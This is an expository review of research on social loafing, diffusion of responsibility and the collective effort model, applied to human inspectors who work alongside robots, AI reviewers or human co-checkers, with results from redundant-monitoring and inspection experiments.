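# Social loafing and reduced human effort alongside AI teammates and AI checkers

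## What is social loafing, and why might a machine cause it?

Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when they do it with others than when they do it alone. Psychologists have studied it in human groups since the 1970s, and some now ask whether a robot or an AI system can cause it too. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people inspect circuit boards less carefully when a robot has already checked them than when they inspect them alone. The inspector looks for cracked capacitors, scratches and bad solder joints on boards where a robot arm with a camera has marked in red the defects it detected. The inspector has to find the defects that the robot missed, which are very few, and remove any marks that are wrong.

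The inspector is social loafing if they put less effort into boards the robot has already checked than into boards it hasn't. The definition depends only on effort, not motive, so the inspector may be loafing without noticing it. Free riding is the narrower case of holding back on purpose because the work of others will secure the benefit anyway. The inspector is free riding if they skim the boards because they expect the robot to catch nearly everything and the factory to ship good boards either way.

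Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, distinguishes free riding from a "sucker effect", in which people cut their effort to stop a slacking partner from benefiting from it. The evidence is an experiment by Norbert Kerr in which people pumped air to reach a target. They pumped less than people working alone both when a capable partner pumped hard (free riding) and when a capable partner slacked (the sucker effect). Their effort did not change when the slacker worked nearby on a separate task, so they were not just copying. A robot arm has no effort to withhold, so it is hard to see how an inspector could feel exploited by one in this way. Free riding therefore seems more likely than the sucker effect when people work beside a machine.

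In diffusion of responsibility, the inspector feels less obliged to catch a crack because the robot could catch it too. That feeling may lead to loafing, but an inspector who has it can still search the whole board out of habit or pride. Social compensation is the opposite of loafing. If the robot often mistakes dust for cracks and overlooks real ones, the inspector may work harder on boards it has checked than on those it hasn't. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation the effects of expectations of co-worker performance*, proposed that people do this when they expect their co-workers to perform poorly on a task they find meaningful.

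Automation complacency, unlike loafing, means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An inspector who gives every board the same lazy glance, with or without the robot's marks, is not loafing, but is complacent if a bad solder joint could cause a dangerous short circuit. If the robot overlooks only one harmless scratch in ten thousand boards, an inspector who eases off is loafing by definition, but may be right to do so. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues) uses "algorithmic loafing" for the related habit of following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through.

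### Ropes, applause and a seizure

The oldest measurements come from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who recorded in the 1880s how hard workers could push or pull a load. Comparing groups with individuals was a side interest for him, and he did not publish the results until 1913. Psychologists long knew them only through a short German summary from 1927, so some later papers call him a German psychologist. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) corrected the account using the original article. In the German summary, people in pairs pulled at 93% of their combined solo strength, people in threes at 85% and people in eights at 49%. Ringelmann blamed the decline mainly on poor coordination. People who pull at different moments or in slightly different directions waste some of their strength.

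Poor coordination and low effort both produce a weak total, so the total alone cannot reveal the cause. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) separated the two in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They first repeated the rope pull with 17 groups of six students, who reached 91% of their solo strength in pairs, 82% in threes and 78% in sixes. Then they blindfolded 36 other students, one at a time, and led each to believe that up to five people were pulling behind him. These people were accomplices who did not pull, though the nearest one swayed the rope by an inch or two and someone occasionally made a sound of exertion. Only one person was pulling, so poor coordination could not weaken the result. The students still dropped to 90% of their solo pull with one imagined partner and 85% with two, but they declined no further with five, when they pulled at 86%. Most of the loss came with the first partner,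 which matters for the inspector, who has only one.

Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, identified another possible explanation for this. The accomplices watched whenever they were not pretending to pull, so a student who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it. In the 1979 experiments, which gave social loafing its name, the researchers asked students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Output per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. In a second experiment, students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they could not hear themselves or anyone else. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed that others were shouting with him. Students reached 82% of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner and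 74% when they believed they had five.

In the same experiment, real pairs managed 66% and real groups of six managed 36%. Loafing therefore accounts for 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six. Latane and colleagues attributed about half the overall loss to loafing and the rest to poor coordination.

One of their explanations is that sharing a reward makes free riding more tempting. If *n* people share the reward for a joint result equally, and nobody can tell who contributed what, each person gets back only 1/*n* of whatever their own extra effort adds. In a group of six, a shout that earns six units of approval returns one unit to the person who shouted.

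The idea of diffusion of responsibility came from research on emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latane (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One of the voices, a recording, began to choke and beg for help in what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut out. That share fell steeply, to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four were, though the groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people).

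Students who stayed in their rooms still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latane suggested that the presence of other listeners spread the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and let each student suppose that somebody had already gone for help. The inspector does not have to suppose that somebody else has acted, because the red marks are visible on the board.

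### Where the machine stands

None of these studies included a machine partner, and a machine can work with a person in several ways. It may do part of the work. In *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, for instance, participants evaluated test reports on cars and could ask a virtual assistant questions. It may check before the person does, like the robot with the circuit boards. It may check afterwards, so the person works knowing that a safeguard follows. Or it may produce the work, such as a report or a piece of code, for the person to review. This last arrangement doesn't quite fit the definition of loafing, since a reviewer has no solo version of the same task to compare with. The natural comparison is with a review of similar work written by a human.

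Software teams often combine these arrangements. A developer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, for review before the team merges it into a project. A coding agent may have written the change, and a separate AI system, called an AI reviewer, may have commented on it before a human reviewer opens it.

The timing of the checks also matters, because two parties can inspect the same item one after the other (a sequential double check) or watch the same thing at the same time (a parallel check). In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey set up a parallel check in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Some participants monitored an automated process alone, while others believed that a crewmate was monitoring it too and that both were responsible.

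A second check is blinded if the second checker cannot see what the first one found, and nonblinded if they can. The inspector's check is nonblinded. The red marks show where defects are and, after a few hundred boards, how good the robot is. Hiding the marks would remove this information, but the inspector would still know that the robot had checked the board, and that knowledge alone may reduce effort. The students who pulled the rope and shouted into the noise could not tell how hard their partners were working, but they still made less effort. Visible marks also make an experiment harder to interpret because they may draw the inspector's attention. An inspector who misses an unmarked crack next to a marked one may have been distracted by the mark while trying as hard as before.

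### Why a machine might have this effect

Organisations add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose a robot misses 5 defects in 100 and an inspector, working alone, finds 80% of the defects on a board. If the inspector stays as careful when working after the robot, one defect in 100 gets past both, but if the inspector's rate falls to 40%, three do. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, criticised the engineering view that safety rises in direct proportion to the number of back-ups. They argued that a person's motivation depends on how reliable the rest of the system seems. A theoretical paper, *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable than one with less.

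A robot takes no share of the credit, so the reasoning about shared rewards does not fully apply to it. But a person's effort still achieves less alongside one. If the robot has already marked 95 of every 100 defects, an hour of equally careful searching turns up about a twentieth as many new ones as it would on unmarked boards. Under the collective effort model, people work in a group only as far as they expect their own effort to lead to outcomes they value, so one would expect loafing here.

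It is less clear whether people treat a machine as a partner. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's presence changed people's performance on simple and complex tasks much as another person's did. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. That would make free riding easier, though the same review finds no consistent effect of AI on cooperation in either direction.

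Some evidence also goes against the idea that responsibility simply diffuses when people work with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a study of 302 people on discrimination in bank loan processing. Participants rated their own responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and at 40.81 when it was a human. The difference is small, and a rating of responsibility is not a measure of work, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply left their duties to the machine.

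### Why effort is hard to measure

Inspection has no measure of effort as direct as a strain gauge on a rope, which comes close to measuring effort itself, so Cymek and colleagues used four indirect measures. Their participants saw blurred images of circuit boards and moved a small window over them with the mouse to bring one patch at a time into focus. The software recorded how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. The researchers also counted how many of the robot's missed defects each person found, and asked people afterwards how hard they had tried.

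People who worked with the robot uncovered as much of each board as people who worked alone, took as long over it and reported as much effort, but they found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working with the robot kept up the routine of inspecting but took in less of what they looked at. They compare this with a study in which most of the airline pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

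An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis had the opposite result. People filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They filled as many bags with a partner as alone and made no more mistakes, but they tended to report the least effort when the partner was a robot.

None of these measures is reliable by itself. Time spent falls with practice as well as with loafing. In the circuit-board experiment, both groups sped up from about 19 seconds a board to about 11, and at least some of that came from practice. The number of defects found depends on eyesight and luck as well as effort, and a good robot leaves few defects to count. Self-reports depend on people knowing what influenced them. The students who heard the seizure said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did, while the response rates show that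 it had.

Questionnaires may also measure something slightly different from effort. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions with a generative AI agent, adapted a loafing scale to assess whether people had passed responsibility to the agent. Scores varied with the interface design for participants with strong preferences, but not for those with flexible ones. A person can feel less responsible and still contribute just as much to the discussion, so these scores are weak evidence about effort.

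Loafing is also harder to detect in a laboratory, because people tend not to loaf when they think a researcher is judging them. Cymek and colleagues therefore kept the experimenter out of sight and avoided eye-tracking equipment, and they suspect that the effect is larger in ordinary workplaces. Field studies could test that, but a factory will rarely have the same inspector search the same boards both with and without the robot.

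## When do people loaf in groups, according to the collective effort model?

Steven Karau and Kipling Williams proposed the collective effort model in *Social Loafing* (1993) to explain why people loaf in some groups and not in others. They built it on expectancy-value theory, an older idea from the psychology of work, which holds that people try hard when they expect the effort to bring them something they want. In a group, the reward also depends on other people's work, and Karau and Williams described where the link between a person's effort and the reward can weaken. They also pooled the results of 78 studies to see when loafing increased or decreased.

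### From effort to reward

To work hard, a person working alone has to believe that trying harder will improve their performance (expectancy), that a better performance will bring some outcome (instrumentality), and that the outcome is worth more than what they give up to get it (value). Shepperd and Taylor (1999), in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, use the example of a student writing a term paper. Her expectancy is low if she thinks she can't write a good paper. Instrumentality is low if the teacher grades arbitrarily, and value is low if the paper barely counts towards her course grade.

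In a group, instrumentality has three parts. The person's own performance has to change the group's performance, the group's performance has to change what the group gets, and what the group gets has to reach the person. The model multiplies all of these together:

motivation = expectancy × (own performance → group performance) × (group performance → group outcome) × (group outcome → own outcome) × value

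Suppose an inspector's factory pays a bonus for shipping clean boards. In this example, the numbers are invented and each link is rated from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). When she works alone, she rates the link between searching carefully and finding defects at 0.8. The link between her performance and the total performance is 1, because she does all the inspecting. She rates the link between clean boards and the bonus at 0.9. She keeps the whole bonus, so the last link is 1, and the bonus is worth 100 to her, ignoring the tedium of the search. Her motivation is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 100 = 72.

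Now a human colleague searches the same boards, and the two of them split the bonus. She thinks the colleague would catch 60% of the defects she finds, so only 40% of her finds make a difference. Her motivation drops to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 14.4, a fifth of what it was, although she is just as skilled and values money just as much. If the factory paid each of them the full bonus, her motivation would rise only to 28.8, because most of her finds would still be redundant.

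The model multiplies the links, so one weak link is enough to lower motivation. If she believes the manager awards the bonus at random, that link is 0, and her motivation would be 0 even if the bonus were ten times larger. If the model added the links instead, a big enough bonus could make up for a broken one.

People usually work for more than one outcome, though, and each outcome has its own chain, so a broken link in one chain may leave them with other reasons to work. If the manager also counts the defects that each inspector finds, for example, an inspector has a reason to search that doesn't depend on her colleague.

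If no link can be stronger than 1, the colleague in the example can at best leave her as motivated as she was alone, so the links alone cannot explain why anyone would work harder in a group. Either the group has to add value, such as not wanting to let her colleague down, or the two must share a target. If they have to clear 100 boards between them and the colleague manages only 20, she has to clear 80 instead of 50.

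### Being judged

Across the 78 studies, Karau and Williams found that people worked less hard in groups than alone, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person in a group works less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. Four conditions affected loafing especially strongly: whether anyone could evaluate individual contributions, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful the task was, and culture. People also loafed less when their contribution was unique and when the group was cohesive. Women loafed less than men, and people in Eastern countries less than people in Western ones.

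As Shepperd describes, Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) followed up the shouting experiments to test the effect of evaluation. They first found the same loafing as before. They then gave each student a microphone and explained that they could now identify how loudly each person shouted on every trial. After that, the students shouted equally loudly whether they thought they were alone or in a group.

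Evaluation potential depends on somebody knowing what a person contributed and having some standard to judge it by. In an experiment by Harkins and Jackson, people listed as many uses as they could for a knife. Some believed everyone had the same object, while others believed each person had a different one, which would make their scores impossible to compare. Identifiable people produced more than anonymous people only if they thought the researchers could compare them with the others.

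Being able to judge their own work can make people loaf less. Szymanski and Harkins told some participants that they would later learn the previous term's average score. Those participants produced more ideas, even when they believed nobody else could tell which ideas were theirs.

### Being needed

Dispensability is the belief that the group result will be the same without one's own effort. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested it with a task in which participants blew air. They led some participants to believe they were better at the task than their partner, and others to believe they were worse. They also varied the scoring rule. The group's score is that of its best member on a disjunctive task and that of its worst member on a conjunctive task.

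The stronger person is therefore needed on the disjunctive task but not on the conjunctive one, and the reverse is true for the weaker person. People who thought they were stronger tried harder on the disjunctive task, while those who thought they were weaker tried harder on the conjunctive one. A general tendency to loaf in groups could not produce this reversal.

The effect of group size was less consistent. In the first experiment, with 189 students in groups of two, four or eight, effort did not fall as groups grew. Kerr and Bruun blamed a flaw in their procedure, removed it, and found the expected decline in a second experiment with 73 students. Anonymity did not cause the decline, because everyone's contribution was identifiable at every group size. Kerr and Bruun therefore called the effect free riding and reserved the term social loafing for effort lost through anonymity. Under the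 broader definition, people who reduce their effort because they feel unnecessary are also loafing.

A double check is a disjunctive task, because a defect stays on the board only if both checkers miss it. This evidence suggests that the checker who feels less capable than the other is likely to ease off. People may not apply the same reasoning when the other checker is a machine.

In an experiment by Harkins and Petty that was closer to inspection, people watched for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. Some believed that three other people were watching the same quadrant, and others believed that they alone were watching theirs. People made more errors only when they thought they shared a quadrant and were also anonymous. Either being judged or being needed was enough to keep them attentive, as one would expect if each gives people a separate reason to work.

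Harkins and Petty also asked people to think of uses for either a knife or a detached doorknob. People loafed when asked about the knife but not the doorknob, perhaps because they doubted that anyone else would think of the same uses for a doorknob. The doorknob scores may also have had little room to fall because a doorknob has so few uses, though Harkins and Petty argued against this.

People who feel needed may even work harder than they would alone. In *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks*, Larson, Bihary and Egan gave people a challenging test of physical persistence, either as an individual task or as a critical part of a two-person task. In the two-person task, each partner did a different part, and the pair's result depended on both parts. People persisted more in the team task, even though nothing suggested that one partner was more capable than the other.

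### Partners who do badly

A partner who does badly makes one's own effort more necessary, so under the model people should try harder. But people tried less hard in the air-pumping experiment on the sucker effect, which Kerr (1983) reported in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*. The effect was particularly strong in men, which may partly explain why men loaf more on average.

Shepperd summarises three experiments in which Williams and Karau found social compensation. In the first, people who were generally distrustful, and so more likely to expect a partner to free ride, worked harder. In the second, a co-worker announced that he was not going to try hard on a task supposedly related to intelligence, and people who heard him made up for it. In the third, people who thought their partner incapable worked harder if they valued the group's result and held back if they didn't.

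The co-worker in the second experiment was unwilling to work rather than unable, and people still compensated for him, so the difference between the two effects isn't that people help partners who can't do the work and punish partners who won't. Karau and Williams would point to the value of the outcome. Few people care much how well a pair pumps air, but a task that seems to measure intelligence matters to most students, so they put up with the unfairness to get a good result. The third experiment supports this explanation because it compared people who valued the result with people who didn't. For the first two experiments, the explanation is plausible, but anyone could have come up with it after seeing the results.

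### Caring about the result

Experiments on meaning and cohesion changed how much people cared. In a study by Brickner and colleagues, students working in pairs wrote down more thoughts about a proposed final examination when it was coming to their own college soon than when it was for another college or was six years away. In a study at a secretarial school, students who believed that their typing speed would be pooled with that of randomly chosen classmates typed more slowly than students working individually. Those grouped with three friends they had chosen tended to type faster than individuals.

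The effect of culture is harder to interpret. Toshio Yamagishi had Japanese and American students work in groups of three that shared their rewards equally, and let them leave the group to be paid only for their own work. Students from both countries tended to leave when leaving was free. When leaving cost them money, the Japanese students left more often than the Americans. Yamagishi argued that cooperation in Japan depends more on people monitoring and sanctioning one another, which the experiment didn't allow. If he is right, the weaker loafing that Karau and Williams found in Eastern countries may depend partly on people being watched, and culture would do little to reduce loafing by an inspector who works unobserved.

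### Shepperd's version and two direct tests

In the same year as Karau and Williams, Shepperd published a similar account of the same research, also based on expectancy-value theory. He gave three reasons why people hold back: they see no value in contributing, they see no connection between their contribution and a good outcome, or they think the drawbacks of contributing are too great. The first two correspond to value and to the links in the collective effort model's chain. The model subtracts drawbacks from value, but Shepperd treats them as a separate cause and includes the unpleasantness of being exploited, so his account readily covers the sucker effect. Karau and Williams are more precise about where a connection fails. An inspector who thinks her colleague will catch everything and one who thinks the manager ignores the results both see no point in searching, but the first sees no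 link between her work and the group's performance, while the second sees no link between the group's performance and the reward.

Shepperd also noted that experiments that made people feel dispensable might have made their contributions seem less valuable too, so it was unclear whether the weak link caused the loafing. Six years later, Shepperd and Taylor tried to change the links while keeping the prize the same.

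In their first experiment, 103 students listed uses for a knife in small groups, after four practice rounds with other objects. Some groups could win pizza or cinema tickets if they finished in the top 10%. The researchers gave these groups false scores after each practice round. The hopeful groups' scores stayed near the 90th percentile, while the discouraged groups' scores fell from the 86th to the 49th. A third set of groups heard nothing about a prize. The researchers told half the students that each person's ideas would be counted, and the other half that the ideas were anonymous.

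In the second experiment, 90 students did the same task without practice rounds. In the hopeful condition, seven groups out of ten would win a slice of pizza for each member. In the discouraged condition, the best four groups out of at least 40 would enter a lottery for a single slice.

| Average number of uses listed | Hopeful | Discouraged | No prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, anonymous | 28.4 | 21.1 | 20.0 |
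| First experiment, counted | 28.4 | 37.9 | 28.4 |
| Second experiment, anonymous | 23.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Second experiment, counted | 24.4 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

As the researchers predicted, the anonymous students worked hard when a good effort was likely to win them a prize, and otherwise did about as much as students with no prize to win. Shepperd and Taylor took this as evidence against a simpler theory in which people only weigh the benefits of effort against its costs, since the prize in the first experiment was the same for everyone who could win one. But the result is still consistent with a cost-benefit theory in which people discount a benefit by the chance of getting it, which is close to how the model's links work.

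Both tests had limitations. In the first, discouraged and hopeful students rated their own effort as equally necessary to the group, so the false scores seem to have changed their view of the group's chances but not of their own part in it. The gap between 28.4 and 20.0 was also significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. In the second, discouraged anonymous students said they wanted the pizza much less than hopeful ones did (2.6 against 6.8 on a nine-point scale). The value they placed on the prize had therefore changed along with their odds of winning it, although the difference in effort remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

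The students' beliefs about the odds were also inaccurate. The researchers told discouraged students that their chance of winning was 1 in 200, or 1 in 20 if their group reached the top four, but on average those students put their chance at 24% if they worked hard. Motivation in the model depends on the links people perceive, so knowing the real odds is not enough to predict what somebody will do.

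### Does loafing hold up on average?

Later research has revised estimates of the average effect more than explanations of its causes. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, pooled 622 comparisons of effort in teams and alone, with a combined sample of 320,632, and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. They built on both the collective effort model and Shepperd's account, and included research on effort gains as well as losses.

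Karau and Williams's average may be right for the studies they had, but it depends on which situations researchers chose to study, and early loafing experiments mostly used anonymous people doing interchangeable work. Relay swimmers are far from anonymous or interchangeable, and when Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances in individual and relay races in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, they reported evidence of effort gains in teams. Losses still appear in other settings. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, members of the largest groups put in roughly 30% less effort than people working independently, measured by counting each person's actions and weighting them by how long they usually took.

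For an inspector, the details of the arrangement matter more than whether the average effect is 0.44 or zero. Torka and colleagues found that the effect of teamwork depended on how dispensable people's contributions were, whether their individual work could be evaluated, and how easily they could compare themselves with their teammates. Depending on dispensability and ease of comparison, people worked less hard or harder than they did alone. The researchers had predicted that the meaningfulness of the task would also matter, but it made no detectable difference.

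They also found that people who worked harder in teams reported doing so, while people who worked less hard did not report working less. Questionnaires are therefore better suited to detecting gains in effort than losses, which lends some credibility to *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams*. In that study, employees' sense of being indispensable during particular events at work predicted gains in effort, while competition with colleagues did not reliably do so. But the data could not show that the first effect was larger than the second, because a statistical model that treated the two as equal fitted just as well.

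### Could the model be wrong?

Shepperd and Taylor write that virtually every study of social loafing can be explained within an expectancy-value framework. They mean this as praise, but it is also the main reason to doubt the framework. A researcher can usually find a link that explains whatever happened, because there are five quantities to multiply and several possible outcomes for each person, and most of these are not measured directly.

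In their own first experiment, for example, discouraged students whose ideas the researchers counted had the highest score in the table, 37.9, which nobody had predicted. The researchers suggested afterwards that these students had worked hard in practice to make up for their group and then felt obliged to keep it up. In pilot tests with only one or two practice rounds, discouraged students had been extremely productive even when they were anonymous, which the researchers attributed to social compensation. Anonymous students consistently eased off only after the researchers extended the practice to four rounds. Both outcomes fit the model, but it can't predict how many rounds of bad news turn compensation into loafing.

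Precise predictions are difficult even with plenty of data. In *Combining theoretical modelling and machine learning approaches*, Eisbach, Mai and Hertel (2024) compared a theoretical model of team effort with a machine learning model, using data from 1,425,926 individual and relay swims. The machine learning model predicted better, which suggests that the theory misses a good deal of what is predictable. This doesn't refute the theory, since a flexible statistical model can use patterns that no theory of motivation is meant to cover.

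Some predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. Kerr and Bruun's is the best of these, because they specified in advance who would try harder under which scoring rule, and an ordinary dislike of effort would not have produced the same result. The prediction that people loaf less on meaningful tasks was also clear, but it failed in the 2021 meta-analysis. This counts against the model, but only partly, because social compensation requires both a meaningful task and a poor partner, and an overall comparison of meaningful and meaningless tasks could miss the effect of that combination.

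The claim that the links multiply has been tested less. If people added up their reasons to work, even a remote prize should have raised effort a little. Among Shepperd and Taylor's anonymous students, it raised the number of ideas by only 1.1 in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second. That fits multiplication, but with about 15 to 17 students in each condition, Shepperd and Taylor could easily have missed a small effect. A better test would offer both a small and a very large prize, to some people whose effort affects the result and to others whose effort doesn't. If the links multiply, the size of the prize should affect effort only in the first group.

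## Do people check less when another person also checks?

According to the collective effort model, people ease off when their own effort seems unnecessary, as it easily can when someone else is also checking. Experiments with human checkers suggest that whether this happens depends on how the checks are arranged. People who monitor the same machine at the same time tend to check it less than people who monitor it alone. When people inspect the same items one after the other, the first person has generally worked as hard as someone working alone. The second has eased off mainly when they could see that the first was very good. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory studies of students and other young adults by psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin.

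### Monitoring a chemical plant in pairs

Cymek and colleagues studied parallel checks in a simulated chemical plant, where 36 participants did three jobs at once for about 48 minutes. The participants calculated orders for chemicals, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitored an automated system that ran a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it planned to take. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on two readings, but if they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared.

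Some participants did all three jobs alone, while others shared the monitoring with a crewmate behind a partition. The researchers told those sharing that only the pair's joint result would count, and that neither would be alerted if the other found an error. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 chambers, while people with a crewmate fully checked 85. As the session went on, people working alone checked more and people with a crewmate checked less. The two groups still reported similar motivation, which fits Torka and colleagues' finding that people who work less hard in teams do not report it.

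Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 chambers, counting each one that at least one of them checked. That was not statistically significantly more than the 112 that solo participants covered, but the experiment was too small to show that the second person added nothing. Two people who worked independently and checked as often as the solo participants would have covered about 137, so by this estimate loafing removed about half of what the second person could have added. Some of the missing effort may have gone into the other two jobs, but the researchers did not report how well people did them.

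The automation in that experiment never failed, so nobody missed anything by checking less. It did fail in two related studies. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested 46 people and found that those with a crewmate checked less and missed unexpected failures more often. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two further experiments. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals even when Cymek combined both partners' results.

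Both studies also included people who had a partner but expected feedback on their own monitoring. They reduced their checking less in the 2013 study, and in the 2018 study they checked about as much as people working alone. This suggests that people loafed because nobody would know what they personally had done, not just because they had a partner.

The oldest study in the series, by Domeinski and colleagues (2007), also found that people checked less and missed more when they believed they shared the monitoring. Participants working alone checked nearly as much as possible, which left a pair little room to do better, so the results could not show whether a second person helped. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) also cites the study as evidence of social compensation.

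### Two people in a simulated cockpit

Studies of simulated flying also found no advantage in having a second person, but the reason may have little to do with loafing. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared students who flew alone with students who flew in pairs. Skitka reports in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that 48 participants flew alone and 48 pairs flew together. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. An automated aid announced when to respond, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

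On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. However, the researchers did not measure how often anyone looked at the gauges, so they could not tell whether people made less effort in pairs. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems while monitoring. The co-pilot may have missed a gauge while working on those problems, or may have noticed it but not spoken up in time.

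Cymek also cites a 2001 aircrew study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues as finding no advantage for teams. Skitka's report describes a companion simulation at NASA's Ames centre that included only two-person pilot crews. If this is the same study, it shows that pairs of pilots still make these mistakes, but it has no comparable group of solo pilots.

### One person after another

In a sequential check, the second person may be able to tell how reliable the first one is. Conte and Jacobs ran an experiment in which people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, the second reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

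Bertovic (2015) had people look for flaws, such as cracks and pores, in ultrasonic images of a copper component. In one study, people who expected a second inspector to follow them found as many flaws as people who worked alone. In another, every participant followed a first inspector who had found only 66% of the flaws. Bertovic told some participants that this inspector was highly experienced and told the rest only that they were working with another person. The two groups found about the same number of flaws.

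Cymek interprets the result to mean that the colleague's visible mistakes influenced people more than the colleague's reputation did. That seems plausible, but nobody in the comparison worked alone, so both groups could have reduced their effort by the same amount. The result is good evidence that praising a mediocre partner does not make people loaf more, but weaker evidence that they did not loaf at all.

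Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared paired checkers with people working alone in two experiments, which again simulated chemical production. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the check was blinded, neither first nor second checkers put in less effort than people working alone. When it was nonblinded, second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, and they cut their own verification substantially and found fewer defects. They did not shift the saved effort to the parallel task for which they alone were responsible. First checkers again kept up their effort.

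Pairs in both experiments still checked more chemicals and found more defects than individuals. But in the nonblinded experiment, the second checker could see only that a product had been rated deficient, not which measurement was wrong, and had to go through all the measurements to confirm the rating. A mark on an X-ray shows where to look, which makes it easier to check the marked spot and skim the rest. Cymek therefore repeated the comparison with marked images and without the competing tasks.

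### Looking for an E in a mammogram

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read the same X-rays. Cymek's participants searched for the letter E in images with a grainy background like a mammogram's. Some images also contained an F, which stood for harmless tissue that resembles cancer. Participants sharpened the blurred images patch by patch with the mouse, as in the circuit-board experiment.

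Each person inspected 320 images, four at a time, and 32 contained an E. The frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. Participants could take as long as they liked, but Cymek asked them to keep the pink frame to a minimum.

Some participants worked alone, and the others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, though nobody had a partner. Cymek made the partners seem real with a joint login, an icon that flashed when files supposedly arrived and, for second inspectors, a wait of about eight minutes before the main task. Cymek later combined the data of first and second inspectors to get results for pairs.

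In the blinded experiment, which had 60 participants, second inspectors could not see their partner's work. Cymek told both inspectors that only their combined performance would count and expected both to loaf, but neither did. They searched for about as long as people working alone and uncovered about as much of each image. They found slightly more targets, but the difference was not significant.

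In the nonblinded experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks on the images and believed their partner had made them. Cymek had scripted the marks. They were perfect for the first 240 images and absent from the last 80, which left nine targets unmarked. This imitated a good colleague who gets tired or distracted.

| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
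|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: area uncovered | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blinded: targets found out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Nonblinded: area uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Nonblinded: unmarked targets found out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Nonblinded: false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

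Blinded pairs found 71% of the targets and spent 15.31 seconds on each image, while people working alone found 40% and spent 7.95 seconds. These totals combine two people's work, so they do not show that having a partner made anyone search harder. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole experiment (3.00, against 1.60 for individuals).

It is less certain that nobody loafed. Cymek chose the number of participants to detect large differences between groups. With about 20 people in each group, a comparison would usually miss an effect as small as the average in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis. Still, the detection results show no sign of a loss, since both kinds of inspector found more targets than people working alone.

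In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, by 1.87 seconds. This gap does not amount to loafing, because second inspectors did not differ significantly from solo inspectors in search time, area uncovered or targets found. About two-thirds of the gap came from first inspectors searching longer than solo inspectors, although that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). Cymek suggests that first inspectors may have worked harder than they would have alone because they knew a partner would see their marks.

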